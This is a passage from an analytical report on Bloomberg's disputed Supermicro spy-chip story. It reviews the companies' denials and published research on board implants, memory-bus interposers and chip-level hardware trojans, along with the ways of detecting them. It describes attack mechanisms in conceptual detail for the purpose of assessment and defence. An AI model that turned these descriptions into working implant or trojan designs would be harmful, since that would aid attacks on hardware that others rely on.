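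This would explain the photographs, which a firmware problem can't. But FitzPatrick was guessing, and part of his guess conflicts with Amazon's denial, in which Schmidt said that the company had found no issues involving modified hardware and had not taken part in a government investigation. A simpler explanation is that Amazon had a study of possible attacks and found no suspicious parts, although nobody has produced such a study either.

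FitzPatrick also offered an ordinary explanation for Appleboum's network connector. He wrote that metal sides on an Ethernet socket are normal magnetic shielding, and that many sockets contain small magnetic parts that people have mistaken for implants before. Neither point explains the traffic that made one server look like two devices. A BMC that shares the server's network card could explain it, because the BMC and the server are separate computers using the same cable. Sepio specialises in finding rogue hardware and ought to have considered this, but outsiders can't check without its data.

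Tait applied the same reasoning to the 2021 follow-up. In a passage Gruber quoted, he bet that the whole saga came from briefings about the 2016 incident, "filtered through so many games of telephone" that it became a story about chips. He also thought a source had misunderstood a defensive briefing, in which the FBI warns companies about what China might do to their suppliers. He believed the reporters missed the error because they mistook impressive job titles for technical expertise.

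This explains Kumar's and Quinn's accounts better than the idea that someone called an infected flash chip a malicious one. Both men learned about the chips at government briefings, and a listener could remember an example of a possible attack as a report of a real one. But both would have had to make much the same mistake, and both remembered hearing about particular boards. Neither Tait nor Bloomberg can show whether the briefings were only warnings.

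A mistaken source can be convincing. Patrick Gray, host of the podcast *Risky Business*, found one person who would corroborate Bloomberg's story. He had known this source for about 15 years, had received good information from them before, and was shown photographs. In a correction to Gray and Boileau's *A podcast on Bloomberg's absolutely wild Supermicro story*, he reported that the source had retracted the claims. Bloomberg's sources may have been better, but Gray had the same reasons to trust his source as Bloomberg had to trust its own.

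### How much a denial proves

A listed company takes a serious risk if it lies about a planted chip. US securities law forbids it to mislead investors about matters important to them, and the fall in Supermicro's shares leaves little doubt that this was important. Knowingly deceiving a congressional inquiry can also be a crime. Pixel Envy (2021), a technology blog, argued that the companies' statements were either true or lies that would bring severe penalties if evidence came out. Saying nothing would have been safer, but Apple and Amazon gave server numbers, dates and descriptions of their internal reports, any of which a leaked document could have contradicted.

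Legal risk doesn't guarantee honesty. Supermicro paid $17.5 million in 2020 to settle with the SEC after an investigation into its accounting (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). The Register noted that Apple and Amazon often escape embarrassment with carefully worded denials, but it found these denials unusually specific and categorical. It is hard to read them in a way that is consistent with Bloomberg's account.

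A secrecy order is an unlikely explanation for the companies' denials. American courts and agencies can forbid a company to reveal that it has helped with an investigation, but such an order normally requires only silence, so a company can obey it by declining to comment. An order that made Apple invent false facts and send them to Congress would be extraordinary. Apple also said that it was not under "any kind of gag order or other confidentiality obligations". Someone could reply that the order required Apple to say that too, but then nothing Apple said could count as evidence.

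A more plausible possibility is that the people who wrote the denials didn't know. Bloomberg reported that Apple had kept its discovery secret from most of its staff. But Bloomberg also reported that Apple began removing its Supermicro servers within weeks and that Amazon audited its whole network. The heads of security at those companies would almost certainly have noticed these efforts.

Apple's general counsel at the time, Bruce Sewell, behaved as if he didn't know of any discovery. Silicon UK's *US, UK Security Services Deny Knowledge Of China Server Hack Probe* reports that he contacted his counterpart at the FBI in 2017 after Bloomberg asked about the alleged investigation. If Apple had reported malicious chips to the FBI two years earlier, he shouldn't have needed to ask. A senior Apple engineer who took part in the internal search told BuzzFeed News, as quoted by Gizmodo, that the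 company had received no chip or board to examine: "We were given nothing." The engineer was also anonymous, so readers can't check this account any better than Bloomberg's.

The officials' statements are weaker evidence, partly because DHS may not have known about the FBI's case. *DHS and GCHQ join the China spy BS brigade*, an article on the trade site Telecoms.com, noted that the agency likely to be running the investigation had not denied it. The article named the CIA, but Bloomberg had attributed the investigation to the FBI, which never denied it. Supermicro's statement that the government had never contacted it about an investigation proves little, because counterintelligence officers don't usually warn a company whose staff they are watching.

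The statements by Coats and Joyce are harder to dismiss. Bloomberg wrote that intelligence officials had taken a specific warning about Supermicro to the White House in 2014, and that the resulting investigation was still open in 2018. Coats, as Director of National Intelligence, would probably have known about a case that large. Joyce might not have known everything the FBI was doing, but he asked the public for witnesses, which he didn't have to do and which would have been odd if he wanted people to lose interest.

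The denials are strong evidence that Apple and Amazon didn't find malicious chips in their servers. They are much weaker evidence about the telecommunications company that Appleboum wouldn't name, or about the boards that Janke's companies supposedly examined for the FBI, because nobody in a position to know has publicly denied those accounts in any detail.

### The dispute in 2026

Gruber noted in 2023, in *Let's Check in on Supermicro, the Target of Bloomberg's 'The Big Hack'*, that no evidence of the chips had appeared in five years and that Bloomberg had still not retracted the story. Both are still true in 2026, and the companies have not withdrawn their denials. Sceptics now argue mainly that no altered board has surfaced, even though Riley himself had predicted that more evidence would come out. The Register once suggested that Bloomberg had accurately reported claims that part of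 the intelligence services was spreading as misinformation. That would explain why officials kept confirming a false story, but there is no evidence for it.

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Supermicro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw over an alleged scheme to smuggle $2.5 billion of hardware containing Nvidia chips to China. He has pleaded not guilty. The charges are not evidence for the 2018 story, because they concern servers allegedly exported to China illegally, and nobody has accused him of adding anything to a board. But they are a reason to be careful with investigations that Supermicro commissions. In 2024, a review led by one of its directors examined 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone had tried to get around export controls. According to Gerut, the dates in the court records indicate that the alleged smuggling was going on at the time.

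## Whether a tiny added part could take over a server

Besides denying that anyone had planted a chip, Supermicro (2018) argued in its letter to customers of 18 October 2018 that such an attack could hardly work. Chief executive Charles Liang and two other executives, who signed the letter, wrote that manufacturing checks make it "practically impossible" to add a working part undetected. They also wrote that an outsider would find it "virtually impossible" to power a device and have it communicate with the BMC without "pin-to-pin knowledge", meaning a complete plan of the board's connections. Supermicro keeps those plans secret, and according to the letter, no single employee or contractor can see all of them.

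Nobody can test the first claim on a workbench, because it depends on how well the factories inspect their boards. The second is much easier to test, and Trammell Hudson, the security researcher mentioned earlier, had done so by the end of the year.

### A device in place of one resistor

When a BMC starts, it reads its firmware from the flash chip as a stream of ones and zeros on a single data line. The stream passes through a resistor with an area of about 1.2 square millimetres. In *Modchips of the State*, Hudson describes the idea of replacing this resistor with a device that looks like it but would change a few bits at the right moment and let nearly all the other data through.

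He didn't need Supermicro's plans for this. BMCs load their firmware from standard flash chips, and the makers of those chips publish data sheets that describe every pin. An attacker has to understand one connection, not the whole board, so Liang's second claim is wrong.

The resistor's position makes the device easy to hide but hard to design. A flash chip normally needs six connections, and the device has only part of one. It has no power supply, so it would have to run on the small current in the data signal, much as a contactless card runs on the reader's signal. It has no access to the clock that times the bits or to the BMC's requests, so it must work out from the passing data how fast the bits arrive and which part of the firmware they belong to. It can change data only by breaking the connection, which can turn a one into a zero but not a zero into a one.

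That last limit would spoil most attempts to edit a program. Much of the firmware is compressed, so a few wrong bits would garble it. But erased flash memory reads as all ones, so a device can write any data into unused space by turning some of the ones into zeros. The firmware Hudson studied had empty space in the area for the BMC's settings. His device made a new file appear there, and the BMC ran the file as it started up. The file only printed a message, but this showed that he could run his own code on the BMC.

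The method worked on about half of starts in an emulator, a program that imitates a Supermicro BMC. Hudson told his audience that it worked "maybe 1 in 8" times on real hardware, then corrected this to about 1 in 80 in the written version. He blamed the low rate on his own limited skill in electronics, and he didn't attempt a live demonstration.

A success rate of 1 in 80 starts would be nearly useless against one chosen server. If its BMC started four times a year, the implant would take 20 years on average to work once. Across 10,000 servers, a single round of restarts would give about 125 successes, and a spy may need only one. But if even a few of the other 9,875 attempts left a BMC unable to start, someone might investigate the cause.

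Hudson also never built a resistor-sized implant, the hardest part of the construction, so he couldn't show that one would run on the power in the data line. His prototype was an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can rearrange, and it was a little larger than the resistor. He didn't think size was a serious obstacle, since a simple processor needs much less than 1.2 square millimetres. Wood, of the security firm NCC Group, agreed, noting that capable microcontrollers come in packages as small as 1.5 mm. But an ordinary microcontroller has separate pins for power and signals, while a resistor has only two ends, so an implant in its place would have to draw its power from the data line.

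### Why new firmware does not remove it

Rewriting or replacing the flash chip doesn't affect an implant like Hudson's, because the malicious data is in the added part. The implant is also hard to detect. An instrument that reads the flash chip requests data in a different order than the BMC does when it starts, so the implant doesn't activate. Monitoring the line during a real start doesn't help if the probe is on the flash chip's side of the resistor, where the data is still correct. The inspector would have to measure at the BMC's contacts, which Hudson describes as much harder.

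A firmware update can still defeat the implant by accident if it moves or removes the data that the device has to recognise. Markettos, the Cambridge researcher, made a similar point in the comments under his Light Blue Touchpaper article, after a reader asked why the attackers wouldn't simply load bad firmware at the factory. He answered that buyers typically update their firmware, which would wipe out the bad version, whereas an implant would survive as long as the software it altered didn't change too much. An attacker who wants access for years therefore has to guess what the manufacturer will change.

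The practical remedy is to replace the motherboard, because a board can have thousands of parts and the defender would need to know which one to suspect.

A better defence would be for the BMC to refuse to run altered firmware. The manufacturer can attach a digital signature, a code that nobody else can produce, and the BMC can check it before starting. *SoK* (Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, 2024) reviews more than fifty attacks on circuit boards and concludes that signature checks would stop this one, whatever the size or position of the added part. Harrison works for Bloomberg L.P., the news organisation's parent company, but the paper describes the technical details in Bloomberg's story as too thin to analyse and examines Hudson's device instead.

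Signature checks were far from universal in 2018. Wood wrote that ASPEED, which makes the BMC chips on Supermicro's boards, did not offer them, while HPE had added them with its iLO 5. He also described how an implant could bypass these checks. Some devices read their firmware twice, once to check it and once to run it, so an implant can alter only the second reading. NCC Group had already built tools that do this.

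*Hello Again* (Werling, Prein and colleagues, 2026) shows how a device on the same kind of line can get past cryptography without breaking it. The researchers put a circuit based on a $5 controller between the flash chip and the mainboard of current laptops. The flash chip holds a record of wrong PIN guesses, which the processor encrypts and protects against changes. They couldn't edit the record, so they interfered with the messages the processor uses to check whether it is up to date. The laptop then accepted an old copy without the wrong guesses. On one machine, they could try every four-digit Windows PIN in 40 hours instead of 69 days.

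Their equipment did not resemble a hidden implant, because they had removed the flash chip and mounted it in a socket on their own board. The first version couldn't keep up with the signals on one of the laptops, so they had to build a faster version. Harrison and colleagues are right that good design can defeat an added part, but the design has to protect the messages on the line as well as the data in the chip.

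### What the hardware engineers objected to

The device in Bloomberg's pictures was different from Hudson's. It had six pins and measured about 1 by 2 mm, and Bloomberg's animation placed it in an empty space meant for an alternative flash chip. Markettos pointed out that six pins would be enough for the four signal wires of a simple flash connection and two power wires. Such a part could follow the clock and the BMC's requests, which Hudson's device couldn't.

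Markettos thought that a chip of medium complexity could alter a limited amount of data, and that this might be enough. The BMC's start-up program has an option to fetch its operating system over the network. A small change to the firmware could make the program fetch it from the attacker's computer, and the attacker could do everything else from there. This would work only if Supermicro had left that option switched on, which he admitted was "a substantial if".

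Several readers disagreed with him in the comments, and some seemed to know the subject well. A self-described hardware design engineer wrote that a part in the pictured position would rest on the board's insulating coating and make no electrical contact. Connecting it would take tiny wires that anyone could see. Markettos accepted that nobody could connect the part neatly during soldering alone. The attacker would also have to alter the layout files that the factory uses to make the bare board. The attack could still work this way, but it would require access to two stages of production.

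The engineer also objected that the real flash chip and the implant would both drive the voltage on the same wire, garbling the data. Markettos replied that the implant could supply more current and overpower the flash chip. Another reader suggested that an attacker who is already changing the layout could run the data line through the implant, which would pass the bits along with a harmless delay of a few nanoseconds. Hudson's design also avoids the conflict, but it needs no new layout because the implant replaces the resistor already in the line.

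That second reader doubted the picture. Markettos had thought a square mark on the part was a silicon chip, but the reader recognised it as the orientation mark on a common radio component, which would look out of place in that area of the board. The reader would have disguised the implant as a second flash chip, so that an inspector who noticed it might assume the factory had fitted both options by mistake. These points suggest that an attacker had better choices than the one Bloomberg drew, though they are weak evidence about what anyone found in 2015.

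The objection Markettos found hardest to answer came from the administrator of a computing cluster, who explained that a sensibly run data centre keeps its BMCs on a separate network with no route to the internet. A BMC that tried to fetch code from outside would get no reply. Markettos agreed that this "isn't a perfect fit". He suggested that the BMC could send data through the server's main network card, though that would take more elaborate code than a simple diversion at start-up. The administrator replied that the BMCs in their own servers didn't appear on the connection this would require.

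A 2018 experiment gives Markettos some support. Nicolas Oberli of Kudelski Security took control of a network card through its management bus, a slow connection that BMCs can use to communicate with other chips. According to Hackaday, he sent packets and intercepted an incoming one, and a monitoring program on the host computer detected neither. Oberli demonstrated the principle with a development board plugged into the top of the card, not with a concealed implant.

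However, hiding packets from the host doesn't hide them from the rest of the network. Wood thought that unexplained traffic was probably the easiest way to detect the attack, and that the companies Bloomberg named would have caught it immediately. He acknowledged that an implant might stay inactive until it received a secret signal, making it much harder to find. Hudson suggested that malicious code in the BMC could move into the host and send its data out with the server's normal traffic. Both ideas are reasonable, but they require much more than a part that changes a few bits.

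### Easier places to attach a part

Hudson thought there was a simpler method. Many boards have a serial console, a connection that engineers use to type commands to a device while testing it. On a server from another large manufacturer, he found that this console gave full control of the BMC without asking for a password. An implant there would only have to imitate someone typing. It wouldn't need to recover timing from the data, and signature checks wouldn't stop it because the firmware is genuine. He hadn't located the console's pins on the Supermicro board.

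Monta Elkins, of the security company FoxGuard, showed in 2019 how little this approach can cost. He took a programmable chip from a hobbyist's circuit board and soldered it inside a Cisco ASA 5505, a firewall for small offices, where it had access to the serial port. He said he could do this in his basement. Computing's *Tiny $2 spy chip can be added to IT hardware* puts the price at $2 for the chip, $150 for a soldering tool and $40 for a microscope. The chip began its attack when the firewall started up. According to Harrison and colleagues, it could reset passwords and change the firewall's settings to let an attacker in from outside.

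Elkins's chip was 5 mm square, according to Sophos News' *Soldering spy chips inside firewalls is now a cheap hack, shows researcher* (2019), which called such chips impossible to see. That is an exaggeration, since a person who opened the case could see the chip, but they might not know that it didn't belong there, which is probably what matters. Elkins also attacked a firewall rather than a server with a BMC, and he relied on a console that trusted anything attached to it. Harrison and colleagues treat that trust as a design mistake that a manufacturer can correct.

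Games consoles are better evidence that an added part can work dependably outside a laboratory. People fitted the first Xbox with "modchips" to get around Microsoft's restrictions on which software it could run. Some of these chips worked on the same principle as Hudson's device, changing the start-up code while the processor was fetching it. Microsoft repeatedly revised its designs, and attackers kept finding new weaknesses, but Harrison and colleagues knew of no board-level attack that worked on the last version of the Xbox 360 or on the Xbox One. Users wanted the modchips there, so the chips could be any size and take their power from the board. They are evidence that a part can reliably alter firmware in transit, but not much evidence on whether it can do so in secret.

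### Devices on the memory connection

In 2025, researchers published three attacks on the connection between the processor and main memory, a much faster part of the server. Modern server processors from Intel and AMD can encrypt a customer's data in memory so that even the company running the data centre can't read it. They can also produce a signed statement, called an attestation, as evidence to a remote customer that this protection is on. Each attack used an interposer, a small circuit that fits between a memory module and the motherboard.

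| Device | What it does | Memory it works on | Cost | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Redirects memory addresses | DDR4 | Under €50 | Limited physical access to the motherboard |
| WireTap | Records memory traffic | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Physical access to the server |
| TEE.fail | Records memory traffic | DDR5, the newer type | Under $1,000 | Physical access and a modified operating system |

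Battering RAM is the closest of the three to a spy's implant. Its inventors said in a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025) that it "turns malicious" only when someone flips a switch. The device therefore passes the checks that the server makes when it starts. Once the switch is flipped, it silently redirects protected addresses to places the attacker controls, which lets the attacker corrupt encrypted data or replay old versions of it. KU Leuven, where part of the team works, said that data-centre maintenance staff might have enough access and that the attack leaves no trace. TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026) notes that the attack also defeats the firmware defences that Intel and AMD had introduced against the team's previous attack.

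The WireTap and TEE.fail attacks only observe memory traffic. WireTap recovered the secret key behind the attestations of Intel's SGX system, as SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reported. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extended the attack to current servers with DDR5 memory. Their attack works because the encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled value. An observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting them and use the pattern to work out a key. With an Intel key, the team could sign attestations for machines that had no protection. They also ran work on NVIDIA graphics processors outside the protected environment while passing NVIDIA's check.

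Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. They don't expect the problem to go away soon, because Intel told them that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no fix because physical attacks are outside what the protection is meant to stop. The remaining defence is physical security. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that well-guarded data centres resist these attacks better, because somebody has to install the device on the machine.

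These results count against another statement in Supermicro's letter, that a board's complexity makes an altered one "highly unlikely" to work properly. The servers kept running with a homemade circuit in the path of their memory signals, which are much faster than those on a BMC's flash line. But none of the three devices took over a BMC. With TEE.fail, the attackers already controlled the operating system and had a laboratory instrument attached to the memory. An operator who wants to cheat customers can arrange that fairly easily, but a spy in a factory has to leave behind a part that works on its own.

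### From one board to thousands

Hudson, Elkins and the memory researchers all had the machine in front of them, knew what software it ran, and could adjust the attack and try again when something failed. Their work still shows that a small added part can take control of a device, and that a chip in the right place can alter a BMC's firmware. A government that wanted to bug a particular server would be in much the same position, since it could buy the same model and practise.

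In a factory operation, the part would have to work on every board despite small variations in components, and then keep working without repair through years of heat, restarts and firmware updates. It would also have to get past inspection, but Harrison and colleagues found that few researchers had studied how subtle a board attack can be, or measured how well detection methods perform against realistic ones. Liang's claim about factory checks is therefore neither proved nor refuted.

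A state with its own chip designers could presumably do much better than 1 start in 80. How much better it would have to do depends on the number of boards. If an implant caused a noticeable fault in only 1% of machines, a company with 10,000 of them would have about 100 faulty servers from the same supplier, which would give its technicians good reason to examine the boards.

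## Whether a chip can be altered without anyone seeing it

A technician can check a suspect server board for added parts by comparing it with the manufacturer's plans. This won't reveal altered circuitry inside a chip that belongs on the board, because every part still matches the plans. The firm that examined Supermicro's boards in 2018 would probably have missed such a change. This possibility doesn't support Bloomberg's story, because its sources described an extra chip. But it does mean that buying new boards may not get rid of an intruder, since the new boards could also contain altered chips.

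Most companies that design chips don't make them. They send a layout file, which describes every shape on the chip, to a specialised factory called a foundry. *T-TER* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) lists only three companies that could make the most advanced chips of the time (Intel, Samsung and TSMC), so even governments had to trust them. An attacker could alter the design while engineers are still working on it, while the layout file is on its way to the foundry (perhaps remotely), or inside the foundry.

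### A trigger and a payload

A typical hardware trojan has a payload and a trigger. The payload does the damage, for example by switching off a security check or leaking a key. The trigger keeps the payload inactive until some rare event that the attacker knows how to cause. Without a trigger, the chip might misbehave during the tests that manufacturers run on every chip, but a good trigger keeps the payload hidden unless the testers happen to cause that event.

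Testers can't check every possible state of a chip. In *Designing and implementing malicious hardware* (2008), King, Tucek and colleagues calculated that even a modest processor has at least 2^655,872 possible internal states. For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms.

A trigger also helps answer FitzPatrick's objection that everyone would notice if millions of altered boards contacted the same server. A trojan with a trigger could be in every chip of a certain model and do nothing except in the few machines where the attacker sets it off. The attacker would still need a way to get the signal to those machines.

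*A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) explains that a more elaborate trigger is less likely to go off in testing but takes more circuitry, which is easier to find by inspecting the chip. Researchers have therefore tried to make trojans smaller. In eight years they went from more than a thousand logic gates, the circuits that each perform one logical operation, to one gate or none.

### A hidden login

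King's team at the University of Illinois built its trojan into the Leon3, a processor whose design is public. They ran the altered design on an FPGA, the kind of reprogrammable chip that Hudson used for his BMC implant. The altered processor ran Linux at 40 MHz.

The attack starts with an unsolicited network packet. Before the operating system can discard the packet, it has to check it for transmission errors, which brings the contents into the processor. The trojan recognises a particular sequence of bytes and copies the attacker's program from the packet into a reserved part of the processor's cache, a small, fast memory. The program runs there, hidden from the operating system. When someone tries to log in to any account, including the administrator's, with the password "letmein", the program changes the result of the password check to "correct". It then removes itself.

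The trojan added 1,341 gates to a processor of about 1.8 million, an increase of 0.08%. Keeping the hidden program constantly active slowed the team's test programs by 13% on average, which an attentive administrator might notice. A quick attack slowed them by 1.34%, compared with 1.32% when the attacker logged in with the real password and stole the same file. The team also designed a version that steals users' passwords, but tested it only in a simulator.

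This is the most useful of the published trojans for a remote intruder, because it requires only a network connection to the machine. An isolated management network would protect a BMC from it, but a server's main processor usually has to accept packets from somewhere. However, the researchers added the trojan by writing 117 lines of code into the processor's design, so an attacker would need someone on the design team or at a company that supplies part of the design.

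### Changing the silicon and leaving the wiring alone

A foundry receives only the finished layout, so it would have to find empty space for a thousand extra gates and connect them all. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013) looked for a change that a foundry could make without adding any circuitry.

One way to alter a chip without visible changes is through doping, the step in which a manufacturer adds small amounts of other elements to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. There are two types of doping, and a transistor needs both in the right places. If the manufacturer uses the wrong type in parts of a few transistors, a logic gate's output stays at one or zero whatever its input. The wires and the outlines of the transistors don't change, so ordinary photographs of the chip look correct.

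The team applied this to a design based on the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Programs use such generators to make encryption keys. This one produces each 128-bit number by encrypting one secret 128-bit value with another. The researchers set all of one value and 96 bits of the other to constants the attacker would know. With only 32 bits left to vary, the attacker would have about 4.3 billion possibilities to try instead of 2^128, few enough for an ordinary computer to get through fairly quickly. The output still looked random to anyone who didn't know the constants, and it passed NIST's standard statistical tests.

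The generator also tests itself whenever the power comes on, by processing a fixed input and comparing a 32-bit checksum of the results with a stored value. Becker and colleagues passed this test by choosing constants that give the same checksum. An attacker could find such constants by simulation, after about two billion tries on average.

This trojan has no trigger and is always active, but nobody without the constants can tell that anything is wrong. The researchers' second example altered two gates in an encryption circuit so that the circuit's power consumption revealed the secret key, while every output stayed the same. This method would work better on a stolen smart card than on a distant server, because a remote attacker can't easily measure a server chip's power use.

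Becker's team worked with layouts and simulations and never made an altered chip. They thought the main difficulty in practice would probably be reverse-engineering the design and learning how the manufacturer tests it. This was easier than usual for the Ivy Bridge generator, because Intel had published a lot about its design and testing.

Their trojan has also proved more visible than it first seemed. Trippel and colleagues cite later work in which researchers detected doping changes with a microscope.

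### A trojan in working silicon

Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan had their trojan, A2, manufactured. It adds a capacitor, which stores electric charge, next to a wire in the processor. Each time the wire switches between zero and one, a little charge flows into the capacitor. The charge leaks away within a few microseconds, so occasional switching has no effect, but many switches in quick succession fill the capacitor and trigger the payload.

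The trigger works by sharing charge between two capacitors, a small one that refills from the power supply and a larger one that accumulates the charge. Each switch raises the voltage on the larger one by

ΔV = C_small × (V_supply − V_now) / (C_small + C_large)

where V_now is its voltage before the switch. The steps get smaller as it fills, and the attacker sets the number of switches needed by choosing the sizes of the two capacitors. A conventional digital counter that did the same job took 91 cells, whereas the capacitor version can take as little as one gate.

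The payload changes a single bit, which records whether the processor is running an ordinary program or the operating system. The researchers connected the trigger to a wire that normal software rarely switches but a specially written program can switch rapidly. An attacker who runs that program gets full control of the machine.

The researchers put A2 into the OR1200, another public processor design, and had the chip made with 65-nanometre features. The attack worked in all ten chips they tested, at six temperatures from −25°C to 100°C. In separate measurements, the trigger fired after an average of about 7 to 14 switches of the wire, depending on the type of trigger and how fast the wire switched. Five ordinary test programs, run at the same temperatures, never set it off. Measuring the chip's power use wouldn't have revealed it either, because the trigger drew at most half a microwatt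 and the readings varied by up to three microwatts.

This is the best evidence that a foundry could make a working trojan, but the OR1200 is far simpler than the Intel and AMD processors in most servers. The researchers compared its complexity to that of a mid-range ARM chip. They had also laid out the chip themselves, so they knew which wire and which bit to use. A foundry would have to work this out from the layout, which the researchers thought it could do by reconstructing the circuit and running test programs on it in simulation. Five test programs are also few compared with everything a fleet of servers might run over several years, any of which could set off the trigger by accident.

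A2 also requires the attacker to be running a program on the machine already. It then turns that program's limited access into full access. This requirement may be easy to meet on a cloud server, since anyone can rent an account.

Trippel and colleagues designed a defence against A2 in which the chip's designer surrounds the most important wires with guard wires. A foundry then can't attach anything to the important wires without cutting or moving a guard, which electrical measurements on the finished chip would reveal. In their evaluation this stopped A2 with an overhead of about 1%. Guard wires only protect against added circuits, but in 2019 the team knew of no stealthy trojan that an attacker could control and that worked by replacing existing parts.

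### Comparing chips with their plans

The obvious way to check a foundry's work is to take a chip apart and photograph it. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tried this in 2023 on four real chips with features of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. One group made ten changes for each chip, and another had to find them without knowing what or where they were.

The chips were not altered. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, Thorben Moos had designed them during his doctorate and couldn't add anything after manufacture. He instead changed the design files so that they no longer matched the chips. This fairly tests whether a comparison finds differences, but nobody had to build a working trojan.

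Designers build chips like these from standard cells, small ready-made blocks, most of which perform one logical operation. Others only fill empty space. Four of the ten changes replaced a filler cell with a working cell, and six replaced one working cell with another. The searchers milled and etched the silicon off the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope, and used software to compare every cell with a reference picture of its type.

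| Feature size | Cells on the chip | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 |

The searchers found 37 of the 40 changes, with 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, few enough for a person to check by eye. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms, and Ruhr University Bochum suggested that a clean room and a microscope designed for chips would give better results.

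This would be harder to do for a server processor. Photographing the 28 nm chip took about 36 hours for an area of just under one square millimetre. At that speed, a chip one centimetre square would take one microscope about five months, and many server processors are larger and have much smaller features. Faster microscopes would help, but the inspection would still destroy the chip, so a buyer could only check samples.

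As with Supermicro's boards, checking a sample is much more likely to catch a change made to the whole production run than one made to a few items. Foundries print chips from a set of masks, which work like stencils, so a trojan in the masks would be in every chip, and checking one chip would be enough.

### Cells that look alike but do the opposite

Puschner's team couldn't say why it had missed three changes at 28 nm. The images were worse at that size, but the cells might also have been more alike. If poor image quality was the cause, a better microscope would solve the problem.

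Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), several of whom had worked on the 2023 study, reanalyzed the same photographs in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*. In these pictures the vias, tiny vertical connections between a chip's layers, show up as bright dots. The researchers combined 50 pictures of each type of cell, which removed most of the dust and noise, and recorded where the dots were. They compared every pair of cells with the same width but different functions. Each pair's score is the share of dots that coincide, so 1 means that the two patterns are identical.

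The average similarity score was between 0.35 and 0.37 at the three larger sizes and 0.5 at 28 nm. Five pairs of cells at 28 nm had a perfect score of 1, as did one pair at 90 nm and one at 40 nm. The closest pair at 65 nm scored 0.97. The researchers had removed most of the noise, so the similarity must come mainly from the cells themselves. A sharper picture of the same dots won't separate two cells whose dots are in the same places.

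Many of the look-alike cells are logical opposites, so an attacker can swap one for the other, and the new cell will look right but always give the wrong output. For example, an inverter turns a one into a zero and a zero into a one, while a buffer passes its input on unchanged.

Dorschel's team used such swaps to build a trojan into the Ibex, a small processor core based on the open RISC-V standard. The core checks whether a program has enough privilege for what it is trying to do. In a 28 nm version of the design, two swaps between inverters and buffers made this check always pass. In a 65 nm version, it took three swaps between XOR and XNOR cells, which give opposite outputs for the same inputs. Any program could then read secret keys from protected memory or bypass the checks on start-up firmware. The replacement cells fitted the existing connections, so the researchers didn't have to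 move any wires.

The researchers never had this chip made. They completed and simulated the layouts, and they could tell what a microscope would show because the 2023 photographs already included nearly all the cells involved.

The 28 nm version is more convincing than the 65 nm one. At 65 nm, no two cells were identical. The team's own detection method missed at most about a fifth of swaps for most of the closest pairs, but about half for one XOR and XNOR pair. If the attacker used that pair for all three swaps, and the misses were independent, all three would go undetected about one time in eight.

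The Ibex trojan is also always active, and it is easier to detect than Becker's weakened random numbers, because a tester can run a program that attempts something forbidden and see it succeed. The researchers acknowledge this and say a stealthier version would need a trigger and many more swapped cells. A2 went undetected while ordinary programs ran, but it adds a component, and Puschner's team found all 16 cells added to the four chips it inspected. None of these researchers has made a chip with a trojan that passes both tests that run programs and physical inspection.

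Dorschel and colleagues also improved the search. Their software asks whether some other type of cell fits the picture better than the type named in the plans. On the 24 replaced cells from 2023 it missed none, including the three that had escaped before. False alarms among replaced cells fell from 136 to 30 at 90 nm and from 343 to 91 at 28 nm. They rose from 11 to 16 at 40 nm, and from 6 to more than 5,000 at 65 nm, where the software mistook bright specks for vias. (The researchers write that false alarms fell at three of the four sizes, but their figures show a fall at only two.)

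The paper is about changes that nobody can see, but its score was still perfect because the 2023 team had chosen its changes at random and evidently none of them used an identical pair. An attacker who had read the paper would use such a pair deliberately.

The authors caution that "indistinguishable" applies only to these photographs and this method, and that other techniques might tell the cells apart. Some can reveal doping, though using them evenly across a whole chip would be expensive. The authors didn't test whether electrical measurements would expose the swaps, and they considered only attackers who exchange one cell for another from the same library, the set of cells that a manufacturer offers to designers. They expect still smaller features to make the problem worse, but this is a prediction, since they had only one library at 28 nm.

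To remedy this in the 28 nm design, the researchers told the layout software not to use the nine cell types that make up the five identical pairs. This made the chip only 0.013% larger and changed its timing and power use by less than 0.05%. An attacker could still insert those cells, but they would no longer resemble any cell that belonged in the design. The designer has to exclude the cells before manufacture, and somebody still has to photograph the finished chips.

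### Trojans already in the design

Comparing photographs of a chip with its plans won't reveal a trojan that was in the plans from the start, because the two will match. A buyer or designer can instead use software to search the plans, and several research groups have trained machine-learning programs to do this. The groups have usually tested these programs on small circuits with trojans added by hand.

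*Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025) describes a system that adds test trojans to much larger designs. It turns a design into a map of connections and scores each wire by how hard it is to control and to observe from outside. High-scoring wires are good places for a trigger because normal activity rarely affects them. The system picks triggers and payloads from a library that a large language model wrote and people reviewed, and a small neural network chooses where to put them. A final check confirms that the chip behaves exactly as before while the trigger is inactive. Processing the largest design, which had about 1.8 million nodes and 9.7 million connections, took roughly an hour.

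The researchers trained three leading detectors on the usual small examples, then tested them on seven of these designs. One detector, HW2VEC, couldn't process the four largest designs. The best, NetVGE, which Popryho's team had developed itself, identified parts of the affected regions with 49% to 70% accuracy. None of the three found the exact trigger.

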